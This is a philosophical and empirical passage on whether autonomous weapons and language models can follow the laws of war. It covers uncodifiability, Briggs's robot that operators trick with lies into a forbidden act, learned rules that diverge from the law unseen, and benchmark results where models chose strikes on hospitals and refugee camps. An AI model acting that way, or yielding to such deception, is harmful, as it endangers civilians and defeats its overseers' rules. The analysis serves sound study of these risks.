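In *Military Frameworks* (2009), John Kaag and Whitley Kaufman argue that moral judgement is ambiguous and contested and does not reduce to a set of rules. If it did, they add, we would probably have found "many or most of these rules long ago".

The past failure to reduce moral judgement to rules is weak evidence that it cannot be done, because until recently nobody needed moral rules that a machine could apply. An army can give a recruit a rough rule and a few examples and rely on him to work out the rest. People can also follow a pattern without being able to state it. For example, English speakers say "a little old house" and find "an old little house" odd, but few could explain why. Still, philosophers have proposed general moral principles for more than two thousand years, and other philosophers have kept finding counterexamples, which gives Kaag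 and Kaufman some support.

The words "many or most" also matter. People have found many moral rules for war, such as the bans on killing prisoners and feigning surrender, and made them law. Nobody has found a complete set, but a robot with a narrow task may not need one.

Disagreement about morality doesn't show that morality can't be codified. Two armies could each write a complete moral code and disagree about which was right. Agreement doesn't show that a code exists either, since the members of Jonsen and Toulmin's commission agreed about particular experiments without sharing the principles behind their verdicts.

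### The child spotter

One plan for improving military robots assumes that their misbehaviour always comes from ambiguous commands. Designers would keep making the commands more precise, for example by defining "combatant" more exactly, until the misbehaviour stopped. Steele and Heinze, in *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*, use Kaag and Kaufman's argument against this plan and describe two kinds of failure that more precise commands would not fix.

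A robot that follows rules could still fail in two ways. First, it could misperceive the situation. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey doubted that even the most sophisticated robot could tell whether a woman was pregnant or carrying explosives. A better definition of "combatant" would not help the robot see what is under her coat. Sharkey thought a soldier would use common sense, though soldiers also get this wrong. Second, the robot could perceive everything correctly and still act wrongly, because acting morally sometimes means making an exception to the rules.

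Kaag and Kaufman give an example from the Iraq War. The Mahdi militia used a child as a forward observer, someone who watches the enemy and tells others where to aim. Forward observers take a direct part in hostilities, so US troops could lawfully have shot the child, but they chose not to on moral grounds. Steele and Heinze point out that armed groups sometimes force civilians to do this work. A robot with orders to attack forward observers would not take that into account.

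A programmer could respond with another rule:

Child(x) → Forbidden(Attack(x))

This rule would have spared the spotter. But it would also stop the robot from shooting a twelve-year-old driving a truck bomb towards a crowded market, so it would need an exception. It would not protect a man who spotted for the militia because it held his family hostage. And if the militia learned of the rule, it would have a reason to recruit more children, whereas it could rely less on soldiers choosing to spare a child at their own discretion.

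The troops broke no rules by holding their fire, though Steele and Heinze treat their restraint as an exception to the rules. The law permitted them to shoot the child but did not require it. A designer can therefore make a robot more merciful than the law requires without making it break the law. Sparing a child spotter endangers whoever the militia attacks with the child's help. The robot's owners may willingly accept that risk if the robot is the only target, but they may not if soldiers or villagers are standing next to it.

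### Uncodifiability

The thesis that no finite set of rules captures right moral judgement is older in philosophy than in the debate about weapons. John McDowell defended it in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), drawing on Aristotle's view that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. McDowell argued that even under the subtlest moral code there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". There are such cases under the rule about children, and there would be under most attempts to repair it.

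Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of particularism, which holds that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles at all. Particularists argue that a fact that counts in favour of one act may count against another. The pleasure an act would give someone is usually a reason to do it, but a guard's pleasure in tormenting a prisoner makes the torment worse. If this is right, it counts against Horty's model of precedent as well as written codes, because each factor in that model always favours the same side. A panel that had recorded a factor as a reason against attacking trucks could not then record it as a reason for attacking some of them.

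Margaret Little observes that good and bad people can both believe that cruelty is wrong. In her view, they differ in how they see a whole situation. A kind person notices when teasing has become cruel, and nobody could write out in full the context that makes the difference. A programmer who gives a robot the rule "do not be cruel" has therefore not given it the ability to recognise cruelty.

These arguments rest on examples and on reflection on how good people think, so they are less certain than a mathematical result such as the undecidability of the halting problem. A philosopher who found a plausible moral code could still prove them wrong. They also concern a person's entire moral outlook. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea needs very little of that outlook, and McDowell's awkward cases may hardly ever arise for it.

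### From uncodifiability to a case against the weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology would not remove. Their first argument relies on uncodifiability:

1. A programmed machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify moral judgement.
2. Nobody can codify it.
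3. Therefore autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. Whoever or whatever decides to kill in war should be able to exercise moral judgement.
5. Therefore there is a strong moral reason against letting autonomous weapons make decisions about life and death.

Purves and colleagues admit that they may be wrong about the philosophy, but they think that if they are right, the argument holds "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". Even so, they do not argue for an absolute ban. They accept that other considerations could outweigh the reason against using autonomous weapons, for example if the weapons behaved significantly better than human soldiers.

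They also argue that the second step doesn't depend on particularism. John Stuart Mill believed in a general moral principle, that we should promote happiness, but wrote that "rules of conduct cannot be so framed as to require no exceptions". W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. He thought that when these duties conflict, a person can only study the situation until he forms a considered opinion about which is weightier. Rule-consequentialists judge acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. One of them, Brad Hooker, says that even finding out whether a rule applies can take "sensitivity, imagination, interpretation, and judgment".

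So a designer can't defend a purely rule-based robot just by rejecting Dancy. But Mill, Ross and Hooker show only that applying principles takes judgement, much as Hart showed that applying open-textured legal rules does. They don't show that a machine could never have such judgement, or that it must use its own. A robot that stops when duties conflict and asks an officer is relying on the officer's judgement.

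### Machines without a moral code

The first step is the weakest. Purves and colleagues support it with the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that computers depend on explicit instructions and therefore cannot reproduce the unspoken knowledge people use in making decisions. Every program does consist of instructions. But the instructions in a neural network tell the computer which numbers to multiply and add, and none of them says when to spare a child. Guarini's network, for one, had no moral principle to work from. A machine of this kind does not need anyone to codify morality first. (Whether such machines judge well is a separate question, which needs evidence about how they behave.)

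A defender of the argument could reply that a trained network is itself a code, because a finite list of numbers determines every answer it gives. Whether this reply works depends on what uncodifiability means. Little denies that anyone could express the relevant context in a finite or helpful form, and a list of a billion numbers is finite but not helpful. If the thesis is only that nobody can write down principles that another person could use, a trained network is not a counterexample, and the thesis is no reason to think the network will judge badly.

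If the thesis is that no finite procedure of any kind could match good moral judgement, it does count against trained networks. But that is a much stronger claim, and McDowell's examples don't establish it. They show that people recognise exceptions their rules omit, but not that the brain does this in a way no machine could imitate.

Purves and colleagues do not commit to a view of what moral judgement requires, if not a code. They mention consciousness, practical wisdom, and the ability to adjust general principles and verdicts on particular cases until they fit together. This neutrality makes their argument acceptable to more philosophers, but it also means they have to show that machines lack whichever of these abilities moral judgement turns out to require. In 2015 they could say that most philosophers of mind doubted that computers could be conscious. It is less clear why a computer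 could never revise its principles in light of particular cases.

MacIntosh wants to automate as much law as possible, but he sees limits. He thinks a robot could take part in some areas of law and morality, as Kant describes them, only if it could set its own ends and care emotionally about achieving them. That would be a reason to doubt that a robot could be a full moral agent, but it has little to do with whether anyone can write the rules down.

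### Whether the weapon decides anything

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) disputes the assumption that autonomous weapons make moral decisions. Purves and colleagues write that such a weapon's purpose is "precisely to make decisions about who should live or die". Heller replies that this treats the machine as a person. In his view, the weapon only carries out the targeting rules that people gave it, so when it kills, those who chose what kinds of people and objects it would target have decided to kill. If he is right, the requirement that whoever decides should have moral judgement applies to them, and they can meet it.

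Heller's reply works better against the fourth step than against uncodifiability, the claim that a description of a kind of target, however careful, will sometimes include someone it would be wrong to kill. The people he has in mind choose a kind of target in advance, such as forward observers, and do not see the child. Heller leaves the moral judgement to humans, but they make it when they choose the kind of target, which is when, according to McDowell, it is least reliable.

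People still disagree about whether it is enough for a human to decide on a kind of target rather than on each use of force. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who thought that a human being should "decide afresh" each time force is used. Gunners who shell a trench do not decide afresh about each soldier in it, and few people think that this alone makes their action wrong. If the standard is too strict for artillery, critics need to explain why it applies to robots.

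### How many mistakes, and of what kind

Even if every step of Purves and colleagues' argument is sound, their conclusion must be weighed against the number of people a weapon would spare. They distinguish three kinds of mistake. A soldier makes an empirical mistake when he takes a broom for a rifle, a practical mistake when he fires a second too late, and a moral mistake when he knows the facts and still makes the wrong choice. They accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes, but claim that machines will continue to make moral ones.

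Suppose that soldiers at a set of checkpoints wrongly kill twelve people in a year, ten through empirical or practical mistakes and two through moral ones. Robots at the same checkpoints would wrongly kill eight, three through empirical or practical mistakes and five through moral ones. The robots have worse moral judgement, as we would expect if moral judgement cannot be codified, but they kill four fewer people. Most people who have to drive through the checkpoints would presumably prefer the robots.

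With different figures, the soldiers would do better. The thesis implies that any code will go wrong in some cases, but not how often, and human judgement goes wrong too. Heller cites decades of psychological research on how bias, fatigue, fear and anger distort people's decisions, particularly in danger. This is a good reason to compare the robot with actual soldiers rather than an ideally wise one, but only testing could show how a particular robot compares with them.

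### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' second argument does not depend on the claim that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules, and it would apply even to machines whose moral decisions were as good as a person's. They argue that someone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons, and that a machine can't act for reasons because that requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. On this view, even a machine that conformed to every moral rule would not be following them.

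Purves and colleagues compare a military robot with two soldiers. One is a sociopath who behaves correctly but is indifferent to moral reasons. The other kills only legitimate targets, but does so out of racial hatred. Many people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if neither ever harmed the wrong person, and Purves and colleagues think we should feel the same about the robot.

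They accept an awkward consequence of the argument. A landmine that could tell soldiers from children would be open to a moral objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They would weigh that objection against the improved mine's advantages. It is hard to imagine the objection outweighing those advantages if the alternative is a mine that kills the children.

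In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) argues that there is very good reason to think this second argument unsound. Two of the philosophers who first made it have also become less confident in it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede that the objection "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. The argument therefore depends partly on what soldiers' motives actually are, which philosophers can't settle by themselves.

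In a different objection, Skerker and colleagues suggest that people who volunteer as soldiers in effect make a contract with the soldiers on the other side. Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only by opponents who can reason morally and understand the value of a human life. They think a machine cannot understand that value, because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. A soldier also cannot pass his permission to kill on to something that cannot bear the duties that come with it. An army that uses robots to kill enemy soldiers therefore breaks the contract.

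Heller's view of the weapon suggests a reply. If the person who launches it is the one who kills, he has not passed his permission to anybody, just as he has not when he launches a guided missile. The contract also does little to explain why killing civilians would be wrong, since they never gave up any right. Skerker and colleagues mainly want to explain why so many people find killing by machine grotesque, and they take no position on whether their objection outweighs the lives such weapons might save. The contract rules out even a machine that makes no mistakes, so a complete moral code would not make the weapon permissible under it.

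### Reading people in civilian settings

Guarini and Paul Bello, one of Bringsjord's co-authors, raised a more practical difficulty in *Robotic Warfare* (2012). A robot that moves from a battlefield without civilians into a town needs to work out what people believe and intend, and it needs open-ended reasoning because almost any fact might matter. For example, a man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a water pipe. A broken pump in the next village would suggest that he is mending a pipe, and his waving at the patrol might too, but no designer could list all such clues beforehand.

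Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, shows that the same difficulty arises even when a robot has only one moral rule and applies it perfectly. He imagines a robot in a room with several towers of soda cans. The robot must not knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator, and the red tower belongs to somebody else. It refuses the order "knock down the red tower". The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. The robot drives into the cans because it was never told that moving forward would knock them over.

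A programmer can add that fact, but the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it. If the robot checks every possible consequence of every movement, it will never finish. It has to consider the consequences that matter without first examining all the others, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem.

The operator can also lie. He tells the robot that its sensor is broken and that the red tower is green, and the robot believes him. Briggs's next version trusts its own sensors, so the operator says that the owner has given him the tower. The version after that stops believing an operator who has given a forbidden order. This defeats the liar, but it also makes the robot useless to an honest person who has forgotten which tower is which. To tell the liar from the honest person, the robot has to find out whether the operator knows the rule,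 whether he realises what his order will do, and whether he still wants it done. The same kind of lie could kill people if an officer falsely told a military robot that the enemy had started using an ambulance to carry ammunition.

This difficulty differs from uncodifiability, because the rule about the towers has no moral exceptions and everyone agrees on what it means. The robot fails because it has too little knowledge of the room or the operator. Briggs thinks nothing in principle prevents a solution, so progress in AI could reduce the difficulty. It would still be a good reason to keep a particular machine out of towns until somebody had shown that it could cope there.

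Designers can also avoid much of the need for judgement by restricting how the weapon is used. Skerker and colleagues cite Guarini and Bello, among others, for the idea that limiting where autonomous weapons operate could soon make it easier to tell targets apart. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* similarly argues that an attacker must either be able to recognise when an enemy is incapacitated by wounds or operate under limits that prevent attacks unless the enemy is clearly not incapacitated. Under such limits, the robot does not have to understand the man beside the road, but it would be kept out of the places where counter-insurgency forces do most of their work.

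### Law for the machine and mercy for people

The troops who spared the child did not need a rule telling them when to be merciful. A robot would not need one either if a person could veto some of its attacks out of mercy. A veto, like a prohibition in a minimally just weapon, could only reduce the number of attacks, but the person could spare the child without giving a reason or defining "coerced". This arrangement does not require moral judgement to be codified, because the person would make the part of the decision that nobody can codify.

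Heller doubts that armies should value compassion so highly. He argues that it is irrelevant to compliance with the laws of war, and in the child spotter case, shooting the child would indeed have been lawful. He also argues that compassion can have bad results, and that the stress and anger of human soldiers do more harm than their compassion does good. This last argument is weaker for a person who supervises the robot from a safe place and has less to fear than a soldier under fire.

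Distance might also make that person less merciful, though Steele and Heinze think it need not. They note that a drone pilot sees his distant target very clearly, much like Walzer's soldiers who hesitated to shoot a naked man. But they also warn that people who use automated targeting can tell themselves that the machine made the decision. An operator who sees the spotter already labelled a lawful target may not look closely enough to notice that he is a child.

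Nobody can veto an attack after the weapon has lost contact. A commander who wanted to protect coerced spotters from such a weapon would have to leave all spotters off its target list before launch, which would also spare the willing ones.

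## Machines that comply without being given the rules

A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon may not care whether it follows any rule, as long as it attacks only what the law allows. If that is all we require, engineers could train the machine on examples of good conduct instead of programming it with the laws of war. The case against ethical robots would then fail, because its first premise is that a machine can act ethically only by following rules someone has given it.

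### Conforming and following

Schieman thinks the law is hard for a machine to follow because it mixes different kinds of rules, uses words whose meanings shift, and contains conflicts. But he has some sympathy with the objection that he may have read Arkin too literally, and that commanders may only want machines whose behaviour accords with the law. If engineers could build such machines, he suggests, everyone in a war might be considerably better off than with human soldiers.

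His reply starts from the philosopher Paul Boghossian's distinction between following a rule and merely conforming to it. For Boghossian, someone follows a rule only if his acceptance of it explains his action and makes it rational. When Schieman types in his office with his shoes on, he conforms to a possible rule that people must wear shoes at the computer, but he isn't following it, because it has no influence on what he does. A machine could conform to the ban on attacking civilians in the same accidental way.

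Schieman adds that criminal courts consider a defendant's intent as well as his conduct. But they do so largely to decide whom to punish and how severely, and nobody proposes to punish the weapon. The better reason to distinguish following a rule from merely conforming to it is that the distinction helps us predict behaviour. A man who keeps his shoes on because of a rule is more likely to still be wearing them on a hot afternoon than a man who just happens to have them on.

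### Something close to the rule

Schieman thinks a machine trained on many lawful actions, but given no means of representing the law, would not learn that attacking civilians is always illegal. At best it would learn "something closely resembling that law", such as a rule against attacking civilians when other things are equal. He sees a vast moral difference between such a rule and the law itself.

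The difficulty is that both rules can fit the same examples. Let Saved(x) be the number of the attacker's own soldiers whom an attack on x would save:

Rule A: Civilian(x) → Forbidden(Attack(x))

Rule B: Civilian(x) and Saved(x) < 1,000 → Forbidden(Attack(x))

If no training example offers a chance to save a thousand soldiers by attacking civilians, the examples don't determine which rule the machine learns. A machine that had learned Rule B would behave correctly until such a chance arose. A million more examples would not help unless some included that kind of case, and engineers can't simply read the network to find out which rule it has learned.

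Writing Rule A into the program solves only part of the problem, because engineers use examples to train the classifier that identifies civilians. If every fighter in the training images wore camouflage, the classifier may have learned to recognise camouflage rather than fighters, and the machine might shoot a hunter wearing it.

Schieman wrote soon after the release of ChatGPT, and some of what he says about learned systems is now outdated. He called them "notoriously brittle", good at cases that fall between known ones but poor at new tasks, and concluded that they might be inadequate for all but the narrowest jobs. That is no longer true of leading language models. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models unfamiliar battles based on real wars and asked them to write their own plans, which the best models did competently in most settings. A colleague's joke that Schieman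 quoted, that machines "aren't even stupid", is also outdated. He did warn that larger networks might acquire new abilities sooner than anyone expected.

Schieman's imagined machine was trained only on examples of conduct, whereas a language model has also been trained on treaties, manuals and commentaries, and can state Rule A when asked. This makes it more likely that the model has learned the right rule, but doesn't prove that it will act on that rule. His concern about opacity has therefore held up better than his concern about brittleness.

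### Learning good habits

Some researchers want machines to learn morality much as children do. In Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, the philosopher Don Howard accepts that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and that this limits where a robot like Arkin's could be useful. He and a colleague, Ioan Muntean, would keep Arkin's rules and add a second layer of neural networks, trained to give the machine moral habits it could adapt to situations the rules don't cover. The idea comes from virtue ethics, which puts good character before rules.

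Arkin objects that a robot acting on learned habits could not reconstruct its reasons for firing, and that its operator could not reliably predict what it would do. Howard answers that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and that they make up reasons afterwards when pressed to justify a decision. He asks why we should demand more of a robot, and notes that researchers are already working on ways for networks to explain their outputs.

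This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that soldiers can always explain themselves. It would do little to help an investigator learn why a drone hit a bus, since a plausible story about the network might hide the fault that caused the attack. The comparison with people is also weaker for prediction, because a thousand drones with the same network share all of its faults, while bad habits vary from soldier to soldier. However, engineers can do what no sergeant can do with a recruit, which is to test the network at a hundred thousand simulated checkpoints before it is used at a real one.

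Another objection is that people don't agree on which morality to teach. Howard thinks this matters less in war than elsewhere. Saudi and American health-care robots might rightly learn different habits about touching patients or seeing them unveiled, but both countries have accepted the main principles of the Geneva Conventions. People who accept the same principle can still apply it differently, however. The experts in Statman and colleagues' study all accepted proportionality but gave very different limits. If two armies trained machines on their own officers' decisions, the machines would probably learn different habits.

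### The soldiers to beat

Soldiers also act without a complete specification of the laws of war. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin argues that a robot must follow those laws better than soldiers actually do, without becoming worse at its mission. He thinks engineers can eventually achieve this in narrow, highly specific situations without reproducing a person's full moral faculties, "but not soon and not easily".

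He points out that a robot, besides having better sensors and no anger, doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it has reliably identified a target. He also hopes robots will avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Such thinking is one explanation for why the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The hope about scenario fulfilment now looks doubtful for at least one kind of machine. When Li and colleagues replaced some of the facts in their battles with conflicting reports, the models tended to pick one version arbitrarily and ignore the other. Replacing 40% of the information this way lowered the tactical score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas removing 40% lowered it only to 0.74.

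Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006), which questioned 1,320 soldiers and a group of Marines in Iraq in August and September 2006. Sara Wood (2007) reported in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. More than a third thought commanders should allow torture to save a comrade's life, and fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour. According to Human Rights First, 17% of each group would treat all non-combatants as insurgents.

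The Army repeated the survey in 2007. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports the soldiers' answers for both years.

| What soldiers reported | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting or cursing non-combatants to their faces | 37% | 34% |
| Damaging or destroying private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
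| Hitting or kicking a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Members of their unit "modifying" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 11% | 8% |
| Members of their unit ignoring those rules to accomplish the mission | 6% | 5% |

In the survey, about 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property unnecessarily. That is hard to reconcile with what Major General Gale Pollock, then the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters in 2007, which was that troops who had bad thoughts had not acted on them.

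The answers about torture suggest that people also learn rules that only resemble the law. The law bans torture without exception, but many of these soldiers and Marines favoured something closer to "no torture, unless it saves a friend". An army can't directly check which rule a recruit has learned, and the recruit may not know either until a friend is in danger.

The survey shows that soldiers are far from ideal, but it is much less useful as a standard for weapons because none of its figures is a rate of unlawful killing. A drone would not curse or kick anyone, as some of these soldiers did. To find out whether it unlawfully kills fewer civilians, we would need to know how often soldiers unlawfully kill civilians in similar attacks.

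Soldiers can also improve. After the 2007 survey, a US general in Iraq ordered ethics training in which leaders showed their troops clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed them for about an hour. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 soldiers in one brigade reported damaging property unnecessarily, compared with 5.0% of 421 soldiers three months afterwards. The share who would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. Warner and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, and heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so a change in the fighting may explain part of the improvement. But if the training caused even half of it, a robot that behaved better than the soldiers of 2006 might not behave better than well-trained ones. The Army would also have improved its soldiers' conduct through examples and discussion,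 without giving them a complete set of rules.

The human standard a robot has to meet depends on whom it replaces. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) proposes that autonomous weapons should match the average performance of systems with a human operator, such as drones. This is probably a harder test than Arkin's. A drone pilot in Nevada isn't in danger either, so the robot's ability to wait gives it less of an advantage over him than over a frightened infantryman.

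### A tolerated rate of error

A robot that does better than soldiers will still kill some civilians. Arkin defends using such robots because they would save lives overall, but many just war theorists don't accept that saving some people can justify wronging others. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) try to show that even on this stricter view, an army may use robots that sometimes kill the wrong people.

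Engineers build a bridge to a required degree of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. That level depends on the costs, the benefits and who bears the risk. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years sweeps the bridge away, the deaths may be nobody's fault. For some products, a single failure doesn't even show that anything is wrong. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient is little evidence that the drug exceeds that limit, so regulators have to look at everyone who took it. Simpson and Müller think the same could be true of a robot that attacked, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants.

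The obvious objection is that civilians in a war zone never agreed to face the robots, whereas drivers choose to use a bridge. The army that sends robots also protects its own soldiers by moving risk onto the other side's civilians. To answer this, Simpson and Müller compare several policies for reducing a danger that threatens 20 million people. The first two come from the philosopher James Lenman.

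| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it is objectionable because a million people face five times their original risk. Policy G is unequal too, yet it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller argue that robots can be like G. Let r1 be the civilians' risk of unjust death from an all-human army, and r2 their risk from an army that includes robots. If r2 < r1, the attacker's soldiers and the other side's civilians are both safer. The civilians would then have no good reason to insist on human soldiers. Simpson and Müller add that r2 must be as low as technology allows, so an army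 must keep improving its robots even after they are slightly better than its troops.

This seems right if r2 is lower for every group of civilians, but a lower average is compatible with a policy like F. Suppose that 9,000 townspeople and 1,000 herders live in a war zone, and that soldiers would wrongly kill 2 in every 1,000 of each group, or 20 people in all. Suppose also that robots would wrongly kill 1 in 1,000 townspeople but 5 in 1,000 herders, because the network sometimes mistakes a herder's staff for a rifle. Total deaths would fall from 20 to 14, but the herders would be much worse off. Lenman's principle, which Simpson and Müller accept, is that precautions must aim at the safety of each affected person. To meet that standard, testers would have to suspect that herders were at special risk and then measure r2 separately for them.

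The size of r2 also depends on how often the army attacks. If robots halve the number of civilians killed per attack but commanders order three times as many attacks, civilian deaths rise by half. Simpson and Müller's comparison covers all of an army's operations, so it can account for this. They acknowledge that robots might also make governments too ready to go to war, and leave that objection open.

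Some people would rather face a higher risk from human soldiers than a lower one from machines. Simpson and Müller compare them to shoppers who would pay a higher price to avoid a tax. They expect the horror of robots to fade with familiarity, as the initial reluctance to use self-checkout tills did. The philosopher Robert Sparrow suggests that killing by robot fails to respect its victims. Simpson and Müller similarly reply that what counts as disrespectful depends partly on convention, and that few people now think artillery more disrespectful than a bayonet. The tills are a poor comparison, since shoppers benefit from using them, while villagers who know robots only as things that attack them have much less reason to get used to them.

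In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow thinks that using autonomous weapons against insurgents, or against infantry in towns, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But he finds that the usual criticisms don't rule out constrained uses against particular kinds of target, so he bases a deeper objection on respect rather than on the machines' mistakes.

Simpson and Müller conclude that governments should regulate the robots instead of banning them, and license each type only after thorough testing. Howard wants the tests to fit the job. The British Brimstone missile, in its autonomous mode, needs to distinguish tanks from passenger vehicles inside a set area, whereas a robot sentry at a checkpoint would need to make much finer distinctions.

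Such tests would have to be large. To be 95% confident that a robot errs in fewer than one attack in 100, testers need about 300 independent trials without a mistake, and to be equally confident of fewer than one in 1,000, they need about 3,000. The trials must also resemble the war in which the army will use the robot. Even 3,000 ordinary trials wouldn't reveal that a machine had learned Rule B.

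### Knowing the law and acting on it

Researchers have begun to test language models on the laws of war. The models in these tests give advice or play commanders rather than steer drones, but they are still good test cases because they learned what they know about the law from text rather than from programmed rules.

*ARMOR 2025* consists of 519 three-option multiple-choice questions based on the US Defense Department's law of war manual, a Marine Corps course on rules of engagement and the department's ethics regulation. Language models turned the rules in these sources into questions, and people checked the answers against the source text. *ARMOR 2025* tested 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Published scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, while guessing would score about 33%. Not every question concerns the use of force. One is about what an ethics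 official must do when another official wants to know whether a general's financial disclosure has been certified.

For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall ran 90 simulations to test how models act in a crisis. In each simulation, a single model played six unnamed countries through 14 turns. Every turn, it chose three actions for each country from a list of 30, for a total of 252 choices per simulation. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets.

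| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

Even LLaMA 3.1 chose to strike civilian targets only about 1.4% of the time, but an officer who ordered such strikes at that rate would be a war criminal. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression. No human players took part, so the results can't show whether soldiers would have done better.

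GPT-4o, which took both tests, shared the top score on the multiple-choice questions yet attacked civilian targets in about a third of its simulations. The two tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the exam questions were explicitly about the law, whereas in the simulation the model had to bring up the law itself while pursuing a country's interests. *ARMOR 2025* says that a high score shows competence in structured judgements, not readiness for autonomous use.

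Vague wording did not cause the strikes on civilian targets, which included a hospital, a refugee camp and a religious gathering. A program with five prohibitions, one for each civilian target, would have blocked all of these strikes. Learned systems may be most useful where rules are hard to write, but here they failed on cases that simple rules would have covered. This failure is a good reason to give a learned planner the kind of short, fixed list of prohibitions that Galliott and Scholz propose.

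Li and colleagues tested nine newer models in January and February 2026. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and discarded any scenario that a model seemed to have memorised. Each model proposed a course of action, and its compliance score is the share of the scenarios' legal constraints that it respected. Five of the models could reason in writing before they answered.

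| Model | Compliance | Compliance with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 42.4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | – |

The three models at the bottom of the table are small enough to run on a laptop, which matters because a weapon that has lost contact with its base can use only the computer it carries. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama 3.2 3B to make it faster, its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, and it still took 17 seconds on average to reach a decision. The leading models already have successors, so these scores reflect early 2026 rather than the present limit of the technology.

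Models that mentioned more of the relevant legal constraints also complied with more of them. Li and colleagues infer that most violations happened because a model failed to identify a constraint, rather than identifying it and then violating it. Written reasoning raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, apparently because the models checked for protected sites or assessed proportionality before deciding. Li and colleagues suggest telling a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. So the models complied more when they did something closer to following rules, though the constraints a model writes down may not determine its choice.

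How often a model refused to answer was a poor guide to how often it complied. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1%, but Claude complied more often. The three commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although Li and colleagues judged those just as violent. Developers had presumably trained the models to avoid certain topics, which is different from teaching them the law.

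### Who writes the answer key

A compliance score depends on someone deciding which answers comply. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for Li and colleagues, including one that turns proportionality into a comparison of expected harm and advantage based on past cases. Three language models then marked the answers by majority vote. These three were also among the nine models being tested, so each helped to mark its own answers.

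Li and colleagues checked this method on 27 scenarios that human experts had also marked. With the checklists, five AI judges agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time on average. Without them, agreement fell to 71.1%, and the judges wrongly marked a fifth of the lawful answers as unlawful. Even with the checklists, the judges disagreed with the experts in about one case in nine on average, which is more often than Claude Opus 4.6 broke the law on the same test. Majority voting may have removed some of the errors, but a gap of three or four points between the leading models is still weak evidence of a real difference.

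Writing the checklists also meant settling questions that divide lawyers. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all the violations, more than any other category, and it is where experts disagree most about where to draw the line. If the American officers in Statman and colleagues' study had written the proportionality checklist, some of those violations might have counted as lawful attacks, whereas a checklist written by non-American academics might have led to a higher count of violations.

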